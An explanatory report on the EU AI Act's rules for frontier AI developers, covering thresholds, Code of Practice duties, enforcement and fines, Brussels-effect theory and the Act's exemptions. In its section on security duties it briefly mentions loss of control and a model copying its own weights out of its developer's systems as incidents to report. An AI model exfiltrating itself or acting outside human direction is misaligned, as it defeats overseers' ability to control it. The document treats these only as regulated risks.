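# EU Regulation of Frontier AI and Its Effectiveness When the United States and China Regulate Differently

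## What the EU requires of frontier AI developers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers subjects ranging from emotion recognition in workplaces to chatbots, which must tell people they are not human. Chapter V deals with companies that develop large AI models, and its heaviest duties fall on developers of frontier AI, an everyday term for the most capable models at a given time.

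In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission attributed the models in the law's top tier to "a handful of companies". Most companies at the frontier are American or Chinese, but the Act binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment kept this rule.

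A company's location does change the other laws it faces. At home, American developers work under voluntary federal commitments and scattered state laws, while Chinese developers work under rules that mostly concern content. This situation is called "regulatory asymmetry", meaning that developers of similar models face binding rules in one jurisdiction and looser, voluntary or no rules in another. The EU has to regulate companies whose engineers, data centres and home governments are mostly out of its reach, and its main leverage over them is that they want to do business in Europe.

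### Which companies count

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Large language models are the most common example. The Act's definition depends on "significant generality", which is hard to apply to an actual model, so the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 that include a computing threshold. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines had set the threshold ten times lower. The threshold is only an indication, so a model that only transcribes speech does not count however much computing power its training used, and a model below the threshold counts if it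 is general enough.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, for money or for free. This can be through a website chatbot, a phone app, a programming interface for other companies' software, a downloadable file or, in limited cases, use inside the developer's own company.

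Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is large, which as a rule of thumb means it used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The European Commission says in its published answers to companies' questions that it expects few modifications to reach that threshold at present, so in practice the duties stay with the original developers. A provider from outside the Union must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting the model on the market, which gives the regulator a contact in Europe.

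### The two tiers of duties

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page in its online edition of the amended Act, has the four duties that every provider owes:

- technical documentation of the model, covering how the company trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, which the provider must hand to the regulator on request
- information for the downstream companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can meet their own duties
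- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting the wishes of rightsholders who have reserved their rights
- a public summary of the content used for training, on an official template.

Only the training summary has to be public under this article. The technical documentation goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, and confidentiality rules protect it. Providers of some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are exempt from the two documentation duties.

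Providers of models with systemic risk, the upper tier, must meet all the obligations above, with no exemption for open-weight models. Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, adds four more. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at the EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

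Some of these duties are broader than their short wording suggests. The duty to assess risk covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the security duty to accidental leaks and to theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The European Commission also reads the reporting duty to cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. A theft of weights from a data centre in Texas would therefore have to be reported to EU regulators if the model is on the EU market.

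### The 10^25 threshold

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are difficult to measure directly, the Commission's *Article 51* presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total has them, unless its provider shows otherwise. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days.

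Computing power is a crude stand-in for capability, but developers know the figure in advance because they have to reserve the chips. The Commission expects a company to estimate the total before it starts a large training run. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, so the Commission can learn about a model before the model exists. If a company fails to report a model and the Commission finds out, the Commission can classify the model on its own authority.

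A provider may contest the classification, and the procedure does not favour it:

1. The provider sends its arguments along with the notification. It has to show that, exceptionally, this particular model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics, for instance with evidence that its capabilities fall short of the most advanced models.
2. Safety measures do not normally help. In the Commission's view a well-guarded model still presents systemic risk, only at an acceptable level.
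3. The Commission accepts the arguments or rejects them as insufficiently substantiated. The upper-tier duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, so the provider must comply while it waits. If it wins, the duties end on the day of acceptance.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. According to another set of answers from the Commission, the criteria include the model's tested capabilities, its number of users, how well it scales and what tools it can use. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after at least six months, but only if it has new reasons.

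The power to designate matters because a small model can be very capable yet fall below the threshold. Its provider does not have to notify anyone, so the Commission must find the model itself. The counting rules make such models easier to produce. A developer that trains a model on text generated by a larger model must count the computing power used to generate that text, unless the text is public, but not the power used to train the larger model. A small model can therefore gain considerable ability that its own total does not reflect. Article 51 partly addresses this problem by obliging the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary.

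### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. A company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the signatories. However, the Code's statement of objectives states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

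The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters. The first two, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider. Under the Transparency chapter, signatories fill in a standard form about each model, including its energy consumption. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarizes the Copyright chapter in five points: keep a copyright policy, let web crawlers copy only what is lawfully accessible, respect notices that reserve rights, take technical and contractual steps against infringing outputs, and give rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

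The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to upper-tier providers and is much the longest chapter. It first requires each signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how the company will find and manage systemic risks. The company must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must have the Framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before release. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

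Then comes an assessment of the model itself, which the company must complete at least once before release:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Some are on a fixed list that every signatory must work through, and the company has to search for others.
2. It analyses each one by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how harm could come about and estimating how likely and how severe it would be.
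3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and goes back to the first step.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms at issue, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction. Lighter testing continues through the model's life, and the company reviews its Framework at least every twelve months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), prepared for an index of company safety practices, summarises the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four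 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

In the third step of the assessment, the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. The argument for this approach is that developers know their models best and that it is hard to set a fixed risk limit for harms nobody has yet measured. The company also has to justify its criteria to the AI Office, and its Framework has to be "state-of-the-art", so it cannot easily do less than its competitors do. But that standard is weak if the whole industry is lax. The Code is mostly a set of procedures, and how much risk remains after a company follows them depends on the company's judgement and on the AI Office's willingness to challenge it.

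CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. It also suggested that the chapter may shape expectations in other countries, a claim that needs separate evidence.

### When the rules took effect

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages. The duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year it received notifications, held technical discussions with the companies and promised to treat signatories who were not yet fully compliant as acting in good faith. Its power to investigate and fine began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment of July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, as the law firm Wilson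 Sonsini told its clients that August.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Some newer releases may also get this grace period, because the Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the first and biggest stage of training) as one model. A company can improve a model a great deal after that stage and sell the result under a new name, and the new release may still qualify if it comes from the same run as a model that was on the market before August 2025. The Commission acknowledges that determining this may take technical details that are not public, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the rules already apply to a given release.

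### The enforcement ladder

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), explains that only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). Companies therefore avoid dealing with 27 different regulators, but no second regulator can step in if the AI Office does little.

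In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Companies that build on a model can prompt the AI Office to look into its provider by reporting alleged infringements through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Whistleblowers can report through a separate tool.

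The Commission's first formal step is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can demand the documentation the provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

If a developer's answers to information requests are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the AI Act, after consulting the AI Board. It can also go straight to an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

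The Commission can then impose corrective measures under *Article 93* of the AI Act, requiring a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. To avoid this, a provider can offer commitments. The Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, likens this to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies and the case ends without a finding that they broke the rules.

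Article 93 lets the Commission order providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which apply to every provider, but this power does not cover Article 55, which contains the upper-tier duties. It therefore omits the most obvious order, which is to carry out a risk assessment that Article 55 requires. The Commission can still fine a frontier developer for breaching Article 55 or restrict its model, but it can order the developer to mitigate a risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern".

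### Fines, and the 7% that does not apply

The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models at any stage of enforcement. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Providers can be fined if they intentionally or negligently break the rules, refuse to provide information or access to the model, or ignore a corrective measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusals, 1% or €7.5 million, but the article has no such tier, so refusals carry the same maximum as other breaches.

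Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. It must also take into account any commitments the company made under the Code. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under Article 101, the Commission may also fine a provider that ignores a request to withdraw its model, just as it may fine one that ignores a request for documents.

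A company that skips its risk assessment or files no incident report can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The 7% maximum that press reports often cite comes from Article 99, which activeMind.legal reproduces. That article sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for practices that the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring and harmful manipulation.

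One company can be exposed to both fine ceilings. If a developer also runs a chatbot on its own model, the chatbot is an AI system, so the bans apply to it. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has had sole charge of systems that a provider builds on its own model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The same officials may therefore pursue the company under either ceiling, depending on whether the fault is in how the chatbot treats people or in how the company managed the underlying model.

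### Four meanings of "effective"

Whether all this works depends on what working means, and there are at least four candidates.

The rules might be effective in the sense that they reach the developers that matter. Legal texts and market facts can settle this by showing which models are above the threshold, which are on the EU market, which are still in the grace period, and which uses the Act exempts. Even if the rules bind a Californian company, they may not cover its newest model if the company has not yet released it in Europe.

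The EU's rules might be effective in the sense that frontier AI developers obey them. The evidence of compliance is what companies sign, publish, file and change, and what the AI Office finds when it checks. This evidence is incomplete because the AI Office must keep most of the paperwork confidential. A year without fines is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that everyone complied or that nobody checked.

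A third possibility is that the law changes conduct outside Europe. Companies might give American or Asian users the safeguards they built for Europe, or other governments might copy the law. Showing this requires comparing countries and ruling out that companies would have done the same anyway because of their own policies or another law.

The last meaning is that risk falls, which is the purpose of the rules and the hardest kind of effectiveness to establish. The harms that most worry the drafters are rare or have never happened, so a year without them is weak evidence that the rules work. Better evidence would be independent tests of whether safeguards hold, records of incidents and near misses, and information about what unregulated developers did over the same period. A company could file every document on time without becoming safer if the limits it set for itself were too loose. It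 could also become safer while a rival that never sells in Europe releases an equally capable model with no safeguards.

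## What theory predicts when one market regulates and others do not

A long-standing worry is that when one country regulates an industry strictly and its neighbours do not, businesses will move to places with looser rules and governments will then compete to loosen their own. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues instead that the EU exports its rules by regulating its own market, without needing treaties or the cooperation of other governments.

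A company that sells in many countries must make a product that meets EU rules to keep its European customers. If making one product is cheaper than making two, the company sells the European version everywhere, which is the de facto Brussels effect. It then has costs that rivals who do not sell in Europe avoid, so it has a reason to lobby its own government for similar rules. Other governments may write EU-style laws because of this lobbying or because they think the EU law is good, which is the de jure Brussels effect.

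The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a count in which 58% of popular websites offered American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, which the GDPR gives to people in Europe.

### Five conditions, tested on frontier models

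The effect doesn't follow from every strict EU law. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists the conditions that Bradford's theory requires:

1. The EU market is large enough that companies want to be in it.
2. The EU has the capacity to design rules and enforce them.
3. The rules are strict, so that a company meeting them will probably meet other countries' rules too.
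4. The target is inelastic, meaning that buyers and sellers cannot easily escape the rules by going elsewhere.
5. The product is non-divisible, meaning that it is impractical or too expensive to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

Frontier models probably meet the first condition. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at about 20% based on AI spending, 22% based on the EU's share of software sales and 15% based on its share of world output. Those figures describe 2021, before ChatGPT, and the market has changed enormously since. Siegmann and Anderljung's distinction between absolute and relative market size is more lasting. The absolute size of the European market determines whether a company stays in it, while its size relative to the rest of the world determines whether the company lets European rules shape what it sells elsewhere.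 A developer with a fifth of its sales in Europe has a strong reason to stay but a weaker one to redesign the product it sells to everyone else.

For EU rules to spread abroad, the industry also has to be global. EU chemicals law spread widely because chemical companies sell worldwide, whereas EU rules on metals did not, because few metal companies operated across borders. Frontier AI looks much more like chemicals in this respect.

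Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. Siegmann and Anderljung rated the EU's capacity as high in general but uncertain for AI. They noted that without enforcement, companies could ignore the rules even inside Europe, and the rules would then have no influence abroad. Data protection is a mixed precedent. European regulators issued an estimated 91 GDPR fines in the law's first year, and the total had reached 990 by the end of 2021. But the Irish regulator, which oversees Google and Facebook because their European headquarters are in Ireland, had left 98% of the major cases referred to it unresolved, according to a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The frontier rules avoid that bottleneck because the AI Office alone enforces them, but enforcement depends on whether the office has enough staff and is willing to act.

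For its rules to spread abroad, the EU only has to be stricter than other countries in some respects. It meets this condition because its duties to assess systemic risk and report incidents go further than voluntary commitments in the United States. The same reasoning does not apply to rules that conflict. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Brussels effect was less likely to reach China, partly because companies that sell both there and elsewhere tend to have separate products already.

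The fourth condition is harder to meet than it appears. European consumers will not move abroad to get a better chatbot, and a developer gains nothing by moving its headquarters, but developers can hold back supply. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that companies might launch in Europe later than in other markets, or not at all. Demand outside Europe matters as well. If the European version of a model is slower or refuses more requests, American customers can switch to a rival's model, so the developer will hesitate to sell that version worldwide.

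Most of the disagreement is about divisibility. Siegmann and Anderljung ask how early in production the European version has to split off from the other one, and they call a split near the start "early forking". A developer chooses data, trains the model, adjusts it with further training, tests it and then puts it behind an interface. A change to the interface is cheap to confine to one region. Tesla, for example, met revised European rules on driver assistance by cutting some Autopilot functions through a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A change to the data can mean training a second model from scratch.

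Applied to the duties in Chapter V and the Code of Practice, this test gives mixed results:

- **Copyright.** A developer decides which websites to copy before it trains the model, so a separate version for Europe would be very expensive.
- **Testing and risk assessment.** These examine the model itself. A developer that has tested a model for dangerous knowledge of biology has tested it for every country in which it sells that model.
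- **Security.** A thief who steals the weights in one country can use them in any other, so protecting only the copies that serve Europeans would achieve little.
- **Filters, account checks and usage limits.** These sit on top of the model, and a developer can switch them on for users in one region and leave them off in others.

Theory suggests that testing and security practices are likely to spread worldwide, but there is less reason to expect this of safeguards at the point of use. This matters for safety because a developer could find a danger through a test done for the AI Office and then fix it only for European users.

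### Rival forecasts

Siegmann and Anderljung concluded in 2022 that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the Act. They were most confident about "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, because the European Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models. They still thought developers would apply EU standards to some large models worldwide, because the law might come to cover those models directly, business customers might require compliance by contract, or developers might want the reputation for compliance. The Act has since come to cover general-purpose models directly. They also expected China to copy more of the EU's rules than the US federal government would, and thought the rules were most likely to enter American law through California.

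*The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a paper on the same draft by the American think tank Brookings, predicted a more limited effect. It distinguished platforms from localised software. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users, so changing them for Europe alone is difficult, and LinkedIn would have good reason to resist incompatible rules elsewhere. A company that builds a different hiring tool for each client and country can follow the EU rules only for its European tools. Factories save money by making everything the same way, but Brookings called code "far more flexible than a 'conveyor belt'". Brookings also doubted that the EU would write the detailed standards alone, because European standards bodies work closely with international ones, where foreign companies and governments have a say.

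Both forecasts rest on the same mechanism and differ mainly on how many products are hard to split by market. A frontier model is closer to LinkedIn than to the hiring tool, since the developer trains it once and serves it worldwide. The applications other companies build on it are closer to the hiring tool. Brookings' scepticism therefore applies less to the rules on models than to the rest of the Act.

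Almada adds two reasons for doubt that have little to do with how companies make products. Many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to run a law like the Act even if they want one, and the EU's approach faces resistance from companies that lobby against it and governments that want home-grown rules. *Risk without borders*, from the Madrid think tank Real Instituto Elcano, also treats good regulation as a precondition for influence in a field that moves this fast. Early signs of the Act's influence on governments and companies are modest. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), found few countries copying the Act, and *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found only "faint traces" of it in model developers' privacy documents.

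In 2024 the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu raised a different worry, that the Act might do harm by spreading. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarises their argument that the Act aims to protect fundamental rights but relies on the much narrower template of product safety law. The EU chose that template because it has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights but can regulate its single market. Product safety law treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, which works for a toy that might choke a child but works badly for discrimination or surveillance that harms a great many people slightly. The template also leaves companies to turn vague principles into technical requirements.

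Other countries do not share the EU's constitutional limits and could write stronger protections, but a country short of expertise may copy the Act anyway. Companies and the public may then take a certificate of compliance as proof that people's rights are safe. This argument is stronger for the rules on systems that decide who gets a job or a benefit than for the frontier rules, because a laboratory accident or a cyberattack fits the product safety template fairly well, although nobody can yet reliably estimate its likelihood.

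Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, questions whether other governments are following the EU. He proposes an alternative account, "experimentalist governance", which Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed for problems that several jurisdictions share and nobody yet knows how to solve. In this theory, each government tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to work, with no one setting the rules for everyone. Rules may converge over time or stay different where circumstances differ.

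Crum gives several reasons why AI fits this picture better than data protection did. Privacy law existed long before the internet, while many of the risks of AI are new and uncertain. Companies partly want regulation because they cannot create public trust on their own. AI applications are easy to adapt to each market, and users can switch models more easily than they can leave a social network. The Act consists largely of procedures and leaves the details to codes and standards that companies and outside experts help write. Crum thinks such an open-ended law is unlikely to become a model for others.

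The point about procedures is right, particularly for the frontier rules, since the Code of Practice lets developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The point about applications is weaker there, because different applications still rely on a single expensive model. Crum also describes the Act as "completely silent" on existential threats, yet the Code that gives effect to its frontier rules requires signatories to assess loss of control. Procedures can also spread to other countries, since a foreign regulator may find it easier to copy a requirement to publish a safety framework than a detailed technical limit.

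### What a developer would calculate

None of these theories requires companies to agree with the EU. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, criticise Bradford for treating compliance as approval. They point out that Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has been fined more than €2.5 billion for breaking the GDPR, so it has clear financial reasons to adapt. Their criticism concerns the legitimacy of EU rules abroad, but their account of Meta's motives fits the economic theory well and suggests examining the amounts of money at stake.

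Siegmann and Anderljung treat the decision as two choices: stay in Europe or leave, and then sell one version or two. A company that stays will sell its European version everywhere if

*revenue lost abroad + running costs of compliance abroad < cost of keeping two versions + cost of meeting other countries' rules separately.*

The company has already paid the fixed costs of European compliance, such as designing the tests, so those costs don't affect this second choice. It could also stay and break the rules, an option that neither choice includes.

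In an example with invented figures, a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and makes €1 billion of profit in the EU. Complying in Europe costs €50 million. On top of that, applying the same rules worldwide costs €30 million, including any customers lost abroad, while keeping a separate EU version costs €100 million. If the developer defies the rules, it faces a 5% chance of the maximum fine (3% of turnover, or €600 million) and a 10% chance of losing its whole EU profit because the Commission takes the model off the market. These risks add €30 million and €100 million to the expected cost of defiance.

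| Option | Cost if worldwide application adds €30m | Cost if worldwide application adds €500m |
|---|---|---|
| Comply worldwide | €80m | €550m |
| Comply with a separate EU version | €150m | €150m |
| Defy the rules (expected cost) | €130m | €130m |
| Leave the EU | €1,000m | €1,000m |

In the first case, the developer complies worldwide and the Brussels Effect appears. In the second, worldwide compliance is not an option, perhaps because the safeguards drive away customers in other countries. Defiance is then cheapest until the chance of a fine passes about 8.3%, when its expected cost reaches €150 million. Above that, the developer complies, but only in Europe.

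Tougher enforcement can therefore make developers comply in the EU without changing what they do abroad. With these figures, a developer that complies in the EU will apply the rules worldwide only if extending them abroad costs less than the €100 million for a separate version, whatever the size or likelihood of the fine.

Little of the deterrent in this example comes from the fine. If the developer were sure that the Commission would never withdraw its model, defiance would cost €30 million. That is less than worldwide compliance would cost, even in the first case, and it would remain less unless the chance of the full fine rose above 13.3%. Developers' beliefs about whether the Commission would withdraw a model therefore matter as much as the text of Article 101, and they can change without any change in the law.

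The example assumes that the company cares only about average cost, knows the probabilities and gets the maximum fine if it gets any. It leaves out damage to reputation, which would raise the cost of defiance. It also leaves out a cheaper kind of defiance, in which a company ignores the rules until the AI Office complains and then complies. This might work because Crum expects fines only after a long exchange with the provider. If it does, the expected cost of waiting is lower than the table suggests, and early compliance depends more on how often the Office checks than on how much it can fine.

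### Risks that cross borders

For many products, uneven regulation is tolerable. If Europe has safer toys than its neighbours, European children are safer. But some of the harms that the frontier rules address, such as an engineered disease or an attack on shared software, can affect people outside the country whose developer was careless.

As a second example, suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster that harms people everywhere. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. If EU rules lead three of the developers to halve their risk to 1%, the total falls to 6.8%. But if one of the other two then becomes more reckless and its risk rises to 5%, the total is 9.7%, slightly higher than before the rules.

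By the same arithmetic, the total risk depends heavily on how many developers the rules cover. If all five halve their risk, the total is 4.9%. If the three regulated developers eliminate their risk and the other two change nothing, the total is still 4%, and stricter rules for those three cannot reduce it.

The 9.6% figure depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the disasters are independent, so that an accident at one developer does not make one at another more or less likely. If the models share a flaw that attackers can exploit in all of them, disasters will tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one will be lower than 9.6%. If they always happened together, the chance would be 2%, and improvements at three developers would not change it while the other two stayed at 2%. The second assumption is that one developer's safety work does not reduce the risk at others.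 In practice it can, because careful companies may publish safety methods that careless ones adopt, and good security at one company can stop a rival from stealing its model.

The other assumption is that every disaster does equal harm. Developers outside the rules may have weaker models. If a disaster from either outside developer would do only a tenth as much damage as one from a regulated developer, expected harm (each developer's chance of a disaster multiplied by its damage, added up) still falls by about two fifths after one of the outside developers becomes reckless. But an outside developer that publishes its model's weights cannot recall them, so its mistakes might do more damage than those of a company that can switch its model off.

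The rise from 2% to 5% is also an assumption, and the whole conclusion depends on it. Rules supposedly slow the careful developers, and the careless one then cuts its testing for a chance to overtake them. But a company whose rivals have slowed down is under less pressure to hurry, and might use the time for more testing. Nobody has measured which reaction is more common among AI developers.

### Whether rules handicap the careful

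Opponents of the Act make a related argument that rules at home burden the companies that obey them and shift the market to those that do not. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, published in Silicon Continent, a newsletter about the European economy, counts 40 large foundation models from American companies in a single year, 15 from China and three from the EU, and argues that the Act looks designed to widen the gap. If careful developers lose customers and engineers to careless ones, the rules could raise total risk, as in the example above.

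Governments may respond by loosening their own rules, which is the classic race to the bottom. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes European leaders who feared falling behind a lightly regulated United States and called for a pause in the Act. Bradford's theory and the race to the bottom both start from the fact that companies dislike paying for rules that their rivals escape. Bradford's theory predicts that companies will adapt to the strict government's rules if access to its market is worth enough, while the race to the bottom predicts that the government will loosen those rules if it fears losing the industry.

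Two points weaken the handicap argument. Silicon Continent's count covers a year before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so those duties are unlikely to explain the gap, though they might still widen it. The Act affects a European company more if most of its customers are European, but that company faces no stricter rules than OpenAI does for the same kind of model.

The burden of compliance depends more on a company's size than on its nationality. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the costs to weigh most on small companies, which spread them over fewer sales. Evidence from the GDPR is inconclusive. Interviews with German start-ups did not show clearly whether it had helped or hurt innovation, while other research found that it favoured large companies. The problem is smaller in the frontier tier, because a company that can afford to train a model above the 10^25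 threshold can probably afford the paperwork. In the first case of the illustrative calculation, complying worldwide costs 0.4% of turnover.

Rules can also help careful companies. Customers cannot easily tell whether a model is safe, even after using it for months, so a developer that spends money on safety may get no credit for it. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that product safety rules can give buyers a signal they trust. A developer that would have tested its models anyway also gains when the law makes its competitors do the same. But the signal only helps if buyers know and care about the rules, and American customers may not.

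The part of the objection that still holds is more about time than money. The Code requires a full risk assessment before release, and because a model can lose its lead within weeks, a delay may hurt a developer far more than the expense of testing. A rival that also sells in Europe faces the same wait, but one that stays out can release its model everywhere else in the meantime.

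## Where the EU rules stop: military use, internal use and other limits

A developer can avoid the EU's rules on frontier AI without leaving Europe if its model falls under one of the AI Act's several exclusions and exemptions. These limit what the Act can achieve, however well the AI Office enforces it. Most are in Article 2, which defines the law's scope, and some are fairly clear. The hardest question, on which lawyers disagree, is whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally or is still testing.

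### Military and national-security use

According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*, the Act does not apply to AI systems sold for military, defence or national-security purposes, or to foreign public authorities that work with the EU under police and judicial agreements.

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) of the Act covers only systems that serve military, defence or national security purposes exclusively. EU lawmakers had little choice, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Recital 24 adds that public international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force.

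Selling to an army therefore does not take a model out of the Act. If a developer offers its model to the European public and a defence ministry also buys it, the developer must still meet the usual duties for the model, but the Act does not cover a targeting system that the ministry builds on it. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model made only for armed forces or intelligence services. Article 2(3) mentions systems and not models, but the purpose of the exclusion suggests that such a model is excluded too. If so, the AI Office would receive no risk assessment for it and no report if someone stole it, although a stolen military model could harm civilians as much as a stolen commercial one.

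### Open-weight models

Article 53(2) exempts the providers of some open-weight models from the two documentation duties. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. One reason for the exemption is that much of what the documents would contain is then already public. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) traces a second, economic reason to recital 102, which is that EU lawmakers expected open models to support research and growth in Europe. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content, because weights reveal little about the data behind them.

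The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, estimated that open-source models match a new frontier capability after about six months, and argued that Europe needs no new law because the Act already mostly covers this. On paper, the Act's duties do cover these models, and they apply equally to the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest ones. Enforcing the duties is harder, because the Commission can order a provider to withdraw an open-weight model that proves dangerous after release, but the copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

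Open models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold keep the exemption unless the Commission designates them as having systemic risk. The AI Office has no documentation on these models by default, so it has less information when deciding whether to designate one.

### Models from before August 2025

Article 111(3) gives companies until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. Companies had trained those models before the rules applied, and the Code of Practice came out only about three weeks before the duties began, so there was a practical case for extra time. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the start of enforcement, cites experts who warn against judging a regulator's action by the developer's name alone, because a model's type and release date determine which duties apply to it.

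This limit matters less over time. The grace period ends in eight months, and any model that clearly benefits from it is already at least sixteen months old, which is a long time at the current pace of releases. The limit matters more for newer products that share an old model's pre-training run and so may share its grace period.

### Research and development

Two provisions exempt research because the Act is meant to respect the freedom of science and support innovation. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if they are built and used for "the sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service.

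Both research exclusions have limits. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on a health-management site, the exclusion for early-stage work does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary tests outside the laboratory with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. Other EU laws also still apply to the research.

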